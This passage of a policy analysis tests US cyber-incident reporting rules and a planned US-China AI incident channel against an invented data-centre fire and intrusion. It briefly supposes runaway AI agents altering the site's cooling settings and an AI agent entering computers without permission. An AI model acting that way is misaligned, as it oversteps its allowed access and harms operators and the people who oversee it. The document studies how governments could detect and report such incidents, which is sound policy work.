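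CISA proposed applying CIRCIA to nearly every large company in the 16 critical sectors. The National Law Review writes as though the final rule will do so, but its text is not public, and many companies asked for a narrower rule. A big data-centre operator would probably fall within the information technology sector. IAPS has urged the government to make sure the rule covers AI data centres.

Even the proposed rule would have helped only a little in the invented case. It covers cyber incidents, so the fire alone would not have triggered it. The 72 hours begin when the company reasonably believes a covered incident has happened, so engineers who cannot tell a bad setting from a break-in could wait a week in good faith. Hidden access that has disrupted nothing might not be serious enough to report, although the proposal does cover some break-ins through suppliers.

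The draft would also let CISA demand information by subpoena, and it would require companies to keep records of a reported incident for two years, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The record-keeping rule would stop a company from throwing away its remaining evidence but would not bring back logs it had already deleted.

For now CISA relies mostly on voluntary reports. On 9 November it introduced a more detailed reporting form that uses standard terms for attackers' methods, so that its analysts can more easily see when two companies are describing the same intruder (MeriTalk).

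### The channel between Washington and Beijing

If state A were China, American officials might soon be able to ask it about some of this through a channel for AI incidents, which the two governments agreed to set up in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical, but the White House wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", where the Chinese government wrote "AI".

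The idea is at least three years old. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes 2024 talks in Switzerland where the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. But that November the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. Talks about an emergency channel resumed in May 2026, after the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

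The channel did not appear to be ready by mid-November. In remarks released on 11 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides were developing it but did not say when it would start or how alerts would work, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). After meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump said they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next round of AI talks was due on 27 November.

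Bessent described the channel as a way to report serious incidents involving each country's own models. An arson attack on an American training site would not obviously qualify. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA he expected the channel to be used when an AI agent gets into computers in either country without permission. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that deliberate attacks carried out with AI should also qualify.

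Triolo added that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, since it cannot pass on incidents it does not know about. CIRCIA's delays could therefore also limit what the US government can pass on.

In the invented case, the channel would be most useful for testing whether runaway AI agents had changed the cooling settings. An innocent Chinese government would have good reason to help, because admitting an accident at one of its companies is safer than letting the Americans suspect an attack during a crisis. But a guilty government could use the channel to pass off sabotage as an accident, so the Americans would have to ask for the developer's records and check them against the site's logs.

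For the fire, they would have to use older channels, such as the embassies or the telephone line that the two defence ministries set up in 2008. These work only if the other side is willing to talk. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart.
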